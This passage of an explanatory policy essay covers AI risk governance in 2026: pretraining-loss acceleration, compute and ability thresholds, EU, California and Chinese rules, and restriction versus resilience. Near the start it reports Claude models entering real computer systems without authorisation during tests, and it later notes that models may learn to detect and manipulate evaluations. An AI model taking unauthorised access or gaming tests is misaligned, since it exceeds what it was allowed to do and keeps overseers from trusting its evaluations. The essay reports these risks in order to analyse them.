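Models can also gain access by accident. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) discusses three incidents, which the company had reported on 30 July, in which Claude models got into real computer systems without authorisation. Anthropic had switched off the models' hacking safeguards for security tests, and a mistake in another organisation's test environment left the models connected to the internet.

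Anthropic blamed a security failure and two tendencies in the models: motivated reasoning (talking oneself into a convenient conclusion) and a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. It had described both tendencies in earlier documents about its models. The models therefore already had the ability and the inclination, and a configuration error gave them access.

SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026) reports that Anthropic raised one of its risk levels from "very low" to "low" in August. The level covers dangers such as an AI model tampering with an organisation's systems or decisions. Anthropic attributed the increase to recent security incidents involving its models, including the attacks during tests. The company also had a more capable model by then, but the incidents showed what existing models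 would do given the chance.

The change is small, and "low" is a judgement rather than a measured probability. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which contains the new level, bases its assessment on several separate claims. It argues that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that severe and widespread bad intentions are very unlikely to have gone undetected, and that monitoring and other controls would probably limit most kinds of harm. Relying on separate claims is sensible, because a mistake about one needn't lead to disaster. But one limitation the report lists is that abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models grow.

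Outsiders have done little to check the assessment. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* as "relatively lightweight", and they relied only on the company's own document.

Companies can at least withdraw an agent's permissions. OpenAI could immediately stop its agents from making purchases, whereas Z.ai can't recall the weights of GLM-5.3. This makes a hasty decision about permissions less dangerous than a hasty release of weights, unless the agent does something irreversible first. Withdrawing permissions becomes harder as people come to depend on the agents. A firm that has let agents run its accounts for two years may no longer have the staff to do the work without them.

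### A sudden fall in pretraining loss

AI companies have given AI agents a lot of their own work. SC Media reports that Anthropic's researchers heavily used an unreleased model, Model 2, to write software and automate engineering. Karnofsky included AI that speeds up AI research among his tripwires because it could bring dangerous abilities in many fields sooner than people expect.

In November 2026 OpenAI published evidence that some of its research had accelerated. The evidence concerns pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict the next piece of text in a large collection of documents. Pretraining loss measures how badly the model predicts. Researchers calculate it by taking the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each piece of text that actually came next, then averaging the results (Raschka, 2026, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*). A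 model that always gives the right piece a 50% probability has a loss of 0.69, and one that always gives it 90% has a loss of 0.11.

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), disclosed the pretraining losses of 13 of the company's models since GPT-3.5, so that developers could compare their progress and agree on safety standards. The loss measures how poorly a model predicts the next piece of text, and OpenAI tested it on a fixed sample of its own code that it had kept out of the models' training. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for METR by Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), calculates that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and then by about 0.156 a year, roughly seven times as fast. This means the typical probability that the models gave to the correct next piece grew by about 2% a year in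 the earlier period, and at a rate of about 17% a year in 2026.

METR's estimates of the ratio range from four to ten, depending on how researchers fit the trend, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the curve's shape may be an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this, but notes that OpenAI admits its sample of code is small.

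### Did AI cause the acceleration?

OpenAI's figures don't show that AI caused the acceleration. The forum post *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) attributes it instead to OpenAI fixing a two-year failure to scale up pretraining. OpenAI could then apply two years of human research at once, with plenty of unused computing power to train larger models. If this is right, much of the acceleration is a one-time recovery.

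The earlier figures fit this explanation quite well. Mowshowitz points out that the loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. A return to normal progress after that long a pause would look like a dramatic acceleration. Anthropic's loss had kept falling before 2026, and Techkoll reports that its acceleration is less clear than OpenAI's.

There is a similar dispute about general ability. Epoch AI found that progress had accelerated on three of four measures, around the time companies introduced models that reason at length before answering. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a blogger's page of short posts on the forum LessWrong, argues that OpenAI's rate of progress roughly doubled in 2024 and Anthropic's in late 2025. Anthropic may therefore have sped up because it adopted the same training methods a year later, rather than because AI agents were helping its researchers.

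METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative from the published version, to avoid helping other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, but outsiders can't properly check them. Even with the full evidence, researchers at both organisations were significantly uncertain about what it meant. METR also tests public models on skills that AI research requires. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found that these skills are becoming harder to measure as they improve.

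AI probably speeds up research at the leading companies, since it writes much of their software, but the public evidence can't show by how much. Lorica (2026) reports in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that Pachocki thinks a burst of breakthroughs in training methods could come as early as 2027, with AI contributing to them.

### What a lower loss doesn't tell us

A lower loss means that a model predicts text better, which isn't dangerous in itself but may make the model better at hacking, chemistry, poetry or all three. Mowshowitz quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that nobody predicted which abilities would appear at which level of loss. A government therefore can't tell from a falling loss whether the next model will be able to design a virus.

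Abilities can also improve a great deal while the loss stays the same. Lorica gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly equal losses but scored 127 and 149 on an index of general ability. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and developers reward its successes. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that pretraining loss does not reflect this stage. Ivanov estimates in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* that open-weight reasoning models with the same loss still improved about half as fast as the open-weight frontier as a whole.

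The sudden fall in loss also doesn't show that AI is becoming more capable seven times as fast as before. Techkoll reports that neither Epoch AI's index of general ability nor METR's own changed trend to match it. METR tentatively suggests that scores also depend on how well models use long written reasoning, which can improve at a different time from prediction.

A forecast that an advance will be harmless still needs to allow for faster progress. Suppose that, at the pace of December 2026, a dangerous ability is four years away, and so beyond the end of 2029. If the pace doubles after the first year, the remaining three years of work will take 18 months, and the ability will arrive in mid-2029. The forecaster could have judged the ability itself correctly and still got the date wrong by a year and a half.

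Faster progress would also leave defenders less time for each new danger. If companies release twice as many important advances a year, hospitals and banks have to respond to them all, possibly with the same budgets and staff.

### The limits that remain

There is a strong case that physical and institutional limits will keep most advances harmless for years even if AI research accelerates. Some of these limits slow the research itself. Suppose an AI research project takes 100 days, of which people spend 60 thinking and programming and 40 waiting for experiments to run on computers. If AI does the thinking and programming ten times as fast, the project takes 46 days. Even if AI did that work instantly, the project would still take 40 days, which is only 2.5 times as fast. To go faster, researchers would need more chips or would have to learn more from each experiment.

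Data may be another limit. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models using methods and text collections from each year between 2019 and 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, while better model designs made it only 3.7 times as efficient. If companies run out of ways to improve their data, pretraining could slow down. Patel and Han have no particular reason to expect this, and they warn that data may matter less for large models. They also mention an argument against a slowdown, that automated researchers could test many possible data improvements by themselves.

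The limits outside AI companies are easier to observe. A more capable model doesn't make human cells grow faster, supply uranium, shorten a drug trial or reorganise an insurer's work. When a harm depends on such steps, faster AI research may bring forward the dangerous advice by much more than it brings forward the damage.

The case is weaker for hacking and codebreaking, where slow physical and institutional processes mostly hold back the defenders.

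Physical limits are also more dependable than institutional ones. Managers can't make cells divide faster, but they can decide in one meeting to stop requiring a person to approve each payment. Competition makes such decisions more likely, because a firm that checks everything will be slower than a rival that doesn't. A forecast that relies on human approval therefore depends on how strong people's reasons are for continuing to require it.

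It is reasonable to predict harmlessness several years ahead for advances that require materials, laboratories or clinical trials. A judgement that a software-only ability is harmless is not reliable for much longer than open-weight models take to catch up, so it needs review about every six months. A change in an agent's permissions calls for a new review immediately, because the agent can use any new permissions the same day.

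## Where do governments and companies draw the line, and is it in the right place?

Governments and companies sort AI advances by the amount of computation used in training, what a model can do in tests, what people use it for, or whether it belongs to a named list of technologies. Each method misses some hazards and burdens some harmless work. Ability tests come closest to measuring danger, but the companies that build the models also set the thresholds, and Anthropic rewrote two of its own in mid-2026. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, would instead single out systems that combine three traits.

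| Basis | Rule | Where the line is | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computation | EU AI Act | More than 10^25 operations in training | In force |
| Computation | California's SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations in training | In force |
| Ability | Anthropic's own policy | For example, AI that doubles the pace of AI progress | Voluntary, last changed in July 2026 |
| Use | EU AI Act's high-risk list | Uses such as hiring and credit scoring | Duties due from December 2027 |
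| Named technology | China's export catalogue | 23 AI technologies | Draft |
| Combined traits | Aguirre's proposal | High autonomy, generality and intelligence together | Proposal only |

### Counting operations

A developer can calculate how much computation a training run will use before it begins. For example, 10,000 chips that each do 400 trillion useful operations a second will do about 3 × 10^25 operations in 90 days, which is above the EU's threshold and below California's. The main advantage of a compute threshold is that a government can require precautions before anyone knows what the model will be able to do. The EU presumes that a general-purpose model above its threshold poses "systemic risk", and the developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or foreseeing that it will, according to AlgeriaTech's *Why 2 August 2026 Is the Real Enforcement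 Date*.

The EU's threshold now looks low. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that it dates from 2023 and that tens of models were about to pass it. Experts and EU governments had urged an update, but as of April the Commission had not committed to one. If GovAI's forecast is right, more than 100 models will exceed the threshold by the end of 2028, many of them far behind the frontier. The law does let a developer argue that its model is an exception.

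A higher threshold would spare those developers but do nothing about small, dangerous models. Training a biology model with 7 billion parameters on 2 trillion pieces of genetic sequence would take about 8 × 10^22 operations, using the common rule of thumb of multiplying the two numbers together and then by six. That is less than a hundredth of the EU's threshold and less than a thousandth of California's. Both rules also apply only to general-purpose models, so neither would cover a specialised biology model of any size.

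Compute thresholds can also miss general models. Distillation lets a developer train a model with much less compute, and connecting an existing model to a million bank accounts requires no further training. Training compute is therefore useful for deciding which models to test, which is roughly how Anderljung and colleagues meant it to be used, but it is a poor basis for deciding whether a model is safe.

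### Anthropic's two new thresholds

Thresholds based on what a model can do, rather than on its size, avoid some of these problems. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary rules for catastrophic risks, includes such thresholds for biological and chemical weapons and for automated AI research.

Anthropic changed its threshold for novel weapons in May 2026. The old one covered AI that could "significantly help" people trying to make them, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The new one covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. A model meets it if a well-funded team could use it to develop and deploy a weapon as destructive as Covid-19 without recruiting one of the perhaps few hundred leading specialists the team would otherwise need.

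The new wording is clearer, since even a good textbook might significantly help a weapons maker. Anthropic says the change better reflects the danger it is worried about. The policy also suggests comparing the team with one that has only the AI of 2023, a fixed baseline that prevents gradual increases in risk from going unnoticed.

But the new threshold is also harder to reach. A model that makes one of those specialists, already employed by a state, three times as fast has helped a great deal without replacing anybody. The Next Web reports that Anthropic says its models may give relevant actors significant uplift but don't meet the new threshold. They may well have met the old one. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi accepts substitution for experts as the main scenario but worries about considering only that one.

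Anthropic's threshold for automated research can be met in two ways. Its models could become able to replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or AI progress could double in speed, with automation plausibly responsible for much of the increase. Doubling means making two years of progress in one. If a model's effective computing power normally grows 9-fold in a year, it would grow 81-fold (9 × 9) at the doubled pace.

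In July Anthropic clarified that progress at a steady or slowing pace does not count toward this part of the threshold, even if it would be much slower without AI. If the easy discoveries ran out and only AI kept progress from falling by half, AI would account for half the company's progress without this part of the threshold being met. Anthropic's reason is that it wants to detect the start of runaway self-improvement, and a steady pace is no sign of that. This is fair, but it means AI could take over much of the research before the threshold had any effect.

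Informed people disagree on whether Anthropic has already crossed this threshold. In its August risk report, the company judged that its research was significantly faster but not yet twice as fast. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concludes that Anthropic has crossed it. She works at METR but was giving her own opinion, and she had not seen the confidential evidence.

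Cotra relies mainly on METR's finding that, in the year to October 2026, the abilities of Anthropic's models improved about twice as fast as in the year before. That doesn't quite settle whether Anthropic has met the policy's threshold, because the policy compares current progress with the fastest sustained pace before AI contributed much to research, which may not have been the previous year's pace. Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. The threshold will not work as an automatic alarm, because experts can interpret it so differently.

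Companies can also be tempted to move a threshold when a model gets close to it. Thezvi expects companies to rewrite a rule if a model breaks it in a way that seems harmless, and to take precautions if a model is obviously dangerous but technically within the rules. He thinks companies should be able to relax their rules when they have good evidence, but that they should need much stronger evidence when a release is pending. A simple protection would be to judge every model by the rules in force when its training began.

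### Why ability tests come out too low or too late

A test can only show what a model did, and the model may be able to do more. Anthropic (2026) discloses on its policy page that some of its early evaluations lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step, or giving it several attempts and keeping the best. A model that succeeds on 10% of attempts looks weak, but it has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts, and a criminal who can check the results will keep trying.

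Tests also stop being useful once models get nearly everything right. The Next Web reports that Anthropic's clearest evaluations no longer register improvements. By February 2026, Anthropic found it increasingly hard to rule out that a model had crossed its research threshold, and deciding took more subjective judgement than the company wanted. Anthropic also warns that models may become better at detecting and manipulating tests.

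Test results can arrive too late because testing can't start until a model exists, and careful testing takes time. In 2024 Anthropic extended the interval between its full evaluations from three months to six because the shorter one led to rushed work. That was probably sensible, but models' hacking ability more than doubles in six months at the rate AISI estimated in February. Outside checks take longer still. METR published its review of the July models on 5 November, almost four months after the date it covered.

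Ability tests can also make a model look more dangerous than it is. In the biology trials, AI improved written plans far more clearly than laboratory work, so a threshold based only on written plans would have restricted models that gave little practical help.

### Judging AI by its use

The EU's high-risk list covers uses of AI in which a bad decision can seriously harm someone, such as hiring, credit scoring, policing and running a power grid. The EU rightly treats the same software differently depending on where it is used. Companies have until 2 December 2027 to meet the requirements for these uses, according to Tech Jack Solutions' *EU AI Act Annex III Delay Confirmed*.

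AI can also be high-risk because it is a "safety component" of a regulated product, such as a lift or a medical device. The EU narrowed that category in 2026. Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* explains that a component now qualifies if its purpose is to prevent or reduce certain risks. AI that only assists the user or improves efficiency doesn't count if its failure wouldn't endanger anyone, and fewer systems will automatically be high-risk as a result, according to Cobalt's *Digital Omnibus on AI*. For instance, software that stops a lift's doors closing on a passenger should count, but software that predicts the lift's busiest hours should not.

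Most of the EU's list is still a false alarm if the standard is $10 billion in damage, but that isn't really a fault, because the EU meant the list to cover smaller harms.

The more serious weakness is that the list depends on what companies say their products are for. A gang that uses a programming assistant to break into hospitals won't register it as a hacking tool, and the developer can truthfully say it sells the assistant for programming. Lists of uses therefore work better against careless companies than against criminals.

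### China's list of technologies

On 16 October 2026, China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. The government took comments until 15 November but required exporters to register certain transfers immediately, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026).

China's draft export controls are partly meant to prevent misuse of AI. The commerce ministry mentioned systems that can write and modify malicious software autonomously, threatening critical infrastructure. But the controls mostly protect China's secrets and its technological lead. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports that the draft would ban exports of the core technology of large models trained on key sensitive national data, and of agents that serve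 defence or core government work. It would also ban exports of some AI chip designs. The same revision adds 12 solar technologies, which are unrelated to AI risks.

A list of named technologies is easy to apply because an exporter can check it before signing a contract. However, it can't include technologies that haven't been invented yet, and it may restrict a model because of the data used to build it, even if the model can't do anything dangerous.

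The exemptions leave larger gaps. Foreigners can still use Chinese models through websites, apps and programming interfaces, and technology that is already public is exempt. An open-weight model such as GLM-5.3 therefore stays available to everyone who has downloaded it. The exemptions make commercial sense for Chinese companies, which are winning foreign customers with low prices, but they mean the controls do little to keep hacking tools from foreign criminals.

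AsiaOne also says Reuters reported in July on talks between Chinese authorities and large technology companies about limiting foreign access to the country's most advanced models, including unreleased ones. Such limits would be much closer to a rule about hazards.

### Autonomy, generality and intelligence

Aguirre argues in *Keep The Future Human* that AI becomes highly risky when it combines high levels of autonomy (acting independently), generality (handling many kinds of task) and intelligence (doing those tasks well). He thinks nobody should build such systems until people can guarantee that they are secure. He calls the alternative, AI that people can control and use, "Tool AI", and believes it could provide almost everything people want from more powerful systems.

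His criterion works well in several cases. It would not restrict DeepMind's hurricane model, which is excellent at one job but has no generality. It would apply to the agents that broke into Hugging Face, which combined all three traits. It would also apply to an AI that could fully replace a remote worker, which makes the criterion unusually relevant to jobs.

Aguirre's criterion misses tools that are dangerous without being general, such as the genome models that design viruses. Aguirre is mainly concerned with AI that people can't control, and a specialised tool used by a skilled scientist is a different problem. The criterion could also cover a cautious office agent that has all three traits but can only read one company's calendar.

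The traits are also matters of degree, and a user can increase an agent's autonomy just by giving it new permissions. Aguirre proposes hard caps on computing power, enforced through law and hardware, along with stricter legal liability for developers. The caps would be easier to enforce than a limit on autonomy, but they would have the same weaknesses as other rules based on computing power. Liability could better address carelessly granted permissions, provided the developer or user can pay for the damage.

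### Do any of these rules cover the economy?

Hardly any of the rules that governments and companies have written or proposed cover economic harm. The EU defines systemic risk broadly enough to include harm to society as a whole, but its code of practice for developers concentrates on weapons, hacking, loss of control and manipulation. California's law excludes lawful job losses. Anthropic's proposal for a federal law would require tests for four risks, none of them economic: biological weapons, hacking, loss of control and automated research. Anthropic chose these because they could plausibly cause severe, hard-to-reverse harm in the near term.

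The high-risk list includes hiring and credit scoring, but mainly to protect applicants. A bank could meet all the requirements for systems on the list while using the same flawed lending model as dozens of other banks. Bank supervisors are better placed to notice this because they can compare banks.

Much of this gap is reasonable. No test of a model can show how much a developer has borrowed to build data centres, and job losses depend heavily on how fast employers adopt AI. Financial regulation and unemployment insurance are better suited to those dangers than a rule about which models a company may release. But passing safety tests doesn't show that a model is economically harmless, because those tests weren't designed to measure economic harm.

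### The price of each mistake

Any rule will sometimes hold back harmless advances and let dangerous ones through. In the earlier invented example, ten of 1,000 advances are dangerous, with an expected damage of $5 billion each. A test that flags nine of those ten and 5% of the 990 harmless advances would flag about 59 in total, of which about 50 are harmless.

The test catches nine of the ten dangerous advances, and holding those nine back would prevent $45 billion in expected damage. Because 85% of the test's alarms are false, the policy would also hold back many harmless advances. It is worthwhile if holding back a flagged advance costs less than about $760 million on average. If holding back prevents only half the damage, for instance because a rival releases something similar, that threshold falls to about $380 million.

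The best way to improve these odds is to start with a response that imposes little burden. A computation threshold could trigger further tests of all 59 advances, and only those that failed would face delay or restricted access. A ban on everything above the same threshold would be much harder to justify.

Holding back useful technology can do lasting harm. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Kapoor and Narayanan recall that the US government once restricted exports of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation into a programmer who had released some. Courts and officials later removed the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping. Delays can also reduce security, because a hospital that can't use a powerful model to search its own software may miss flaws that criminals could find.

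A company that has been too cautious can usually release the model later, but it can't recall weights it has already published. Companies are nonetheless likely to loosen their safeguards too readily, because customers complain when a filter blocks an innocent question and nobody can point to the attacks it prevented.

### Restrict AI or prepare for it?

Kapoor and Narayanan think governments should concentrate on resilience, the ability to withstand and recover from harm. They argue that restrictions gain a few months at most. Nuclear non-proliferation needed inspectors, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation, and it was enforceable only because bombs need enriched uranium. They think AI has no comparable physical bottleneck because the main techniques are widely known.

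They also fear that mild restrictions would lead to severe ones. To keep an ability from spreading, a government would have to control open-weight models and even online access to capable closed ones, probably through licences. A single discovery that made training much cheaper could then undo the effort, and the damage would be greater if the country had neglected its other defences.

They don't oppose every restriction. They consider voluntary testing before release fairly mild and think it could give defenders time, and they call controls on chip exports modest. They object most to measures that act on predicted harm, burden companies that haven't caused it, and bypass normal lawmaking.

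As an alternative, Kapoor and Narayanan propose paying people to find flaws in the software of schools and hospitals as well as technology firms, screening orders for synthetic DNA, tracking dangerous materials, and asking trusted experts to try to defeat these controls. They admit that such measures are politically difficult because legislators must fund them and many agencies must cooperate, whereas a president can restrict a few companies by order.

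Their opponents reply that a few months can matter a great deal. In the earlier example of 12,000 vulnerable systems, three extra months cut the hospitals' exposure by three-quarters. Delays also matter more if research speeds up. If AI improves twice as fast, a four-month delay holds back as much new ability as an eight-month delay did before.

Even the most resilient society also can't undo some damage, such as deaths in a pandemic. Thompson, the main opponent in the essay, is willing to keep some products off the market, but Kapoor and Narayanan point out that he doesn't specify which restrictions he wants. That makes his policy hard to judge.

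Anthropic used to promise safeguards that would keep the risk from its own models acceptable whatever its rivals did. It now separates what it will do from what it recommends for the whole industry, because if careful developers paused, the least careful could set the pace. The company still promises to delay a highly capable model until it can make a strong case for safety, but only if it is clearly ahead or has strong evidence that its competitors are taking similar care. This is an argument for common rules, since an individual company's promises become less dependable as competition increases.

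Restriction and resilience work better together than either side's argument suggests. In hacking, for example, money spent on fixing software flaws goes further if attackers don't yet have the model. The case for restriction is strongest when a model gives scientists substantial help with pandemic viruses and its developer is considering publishing the weights, because neither the release nor any resulting deaths could be reversed. The case is much weaker for a shopping agent whose developer can withdraw its permissions.

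Kapoor and Narayanan ask supporters of restriction to say where they would stop. One answer is to make each restriction expire after six months unless the government can show that hospitals, laboratories or software makers are using the time to strengthen their defences. This would prevent a temporary measure from becoming permanent by default, but a government could still restrict a model and never pay for better defences.
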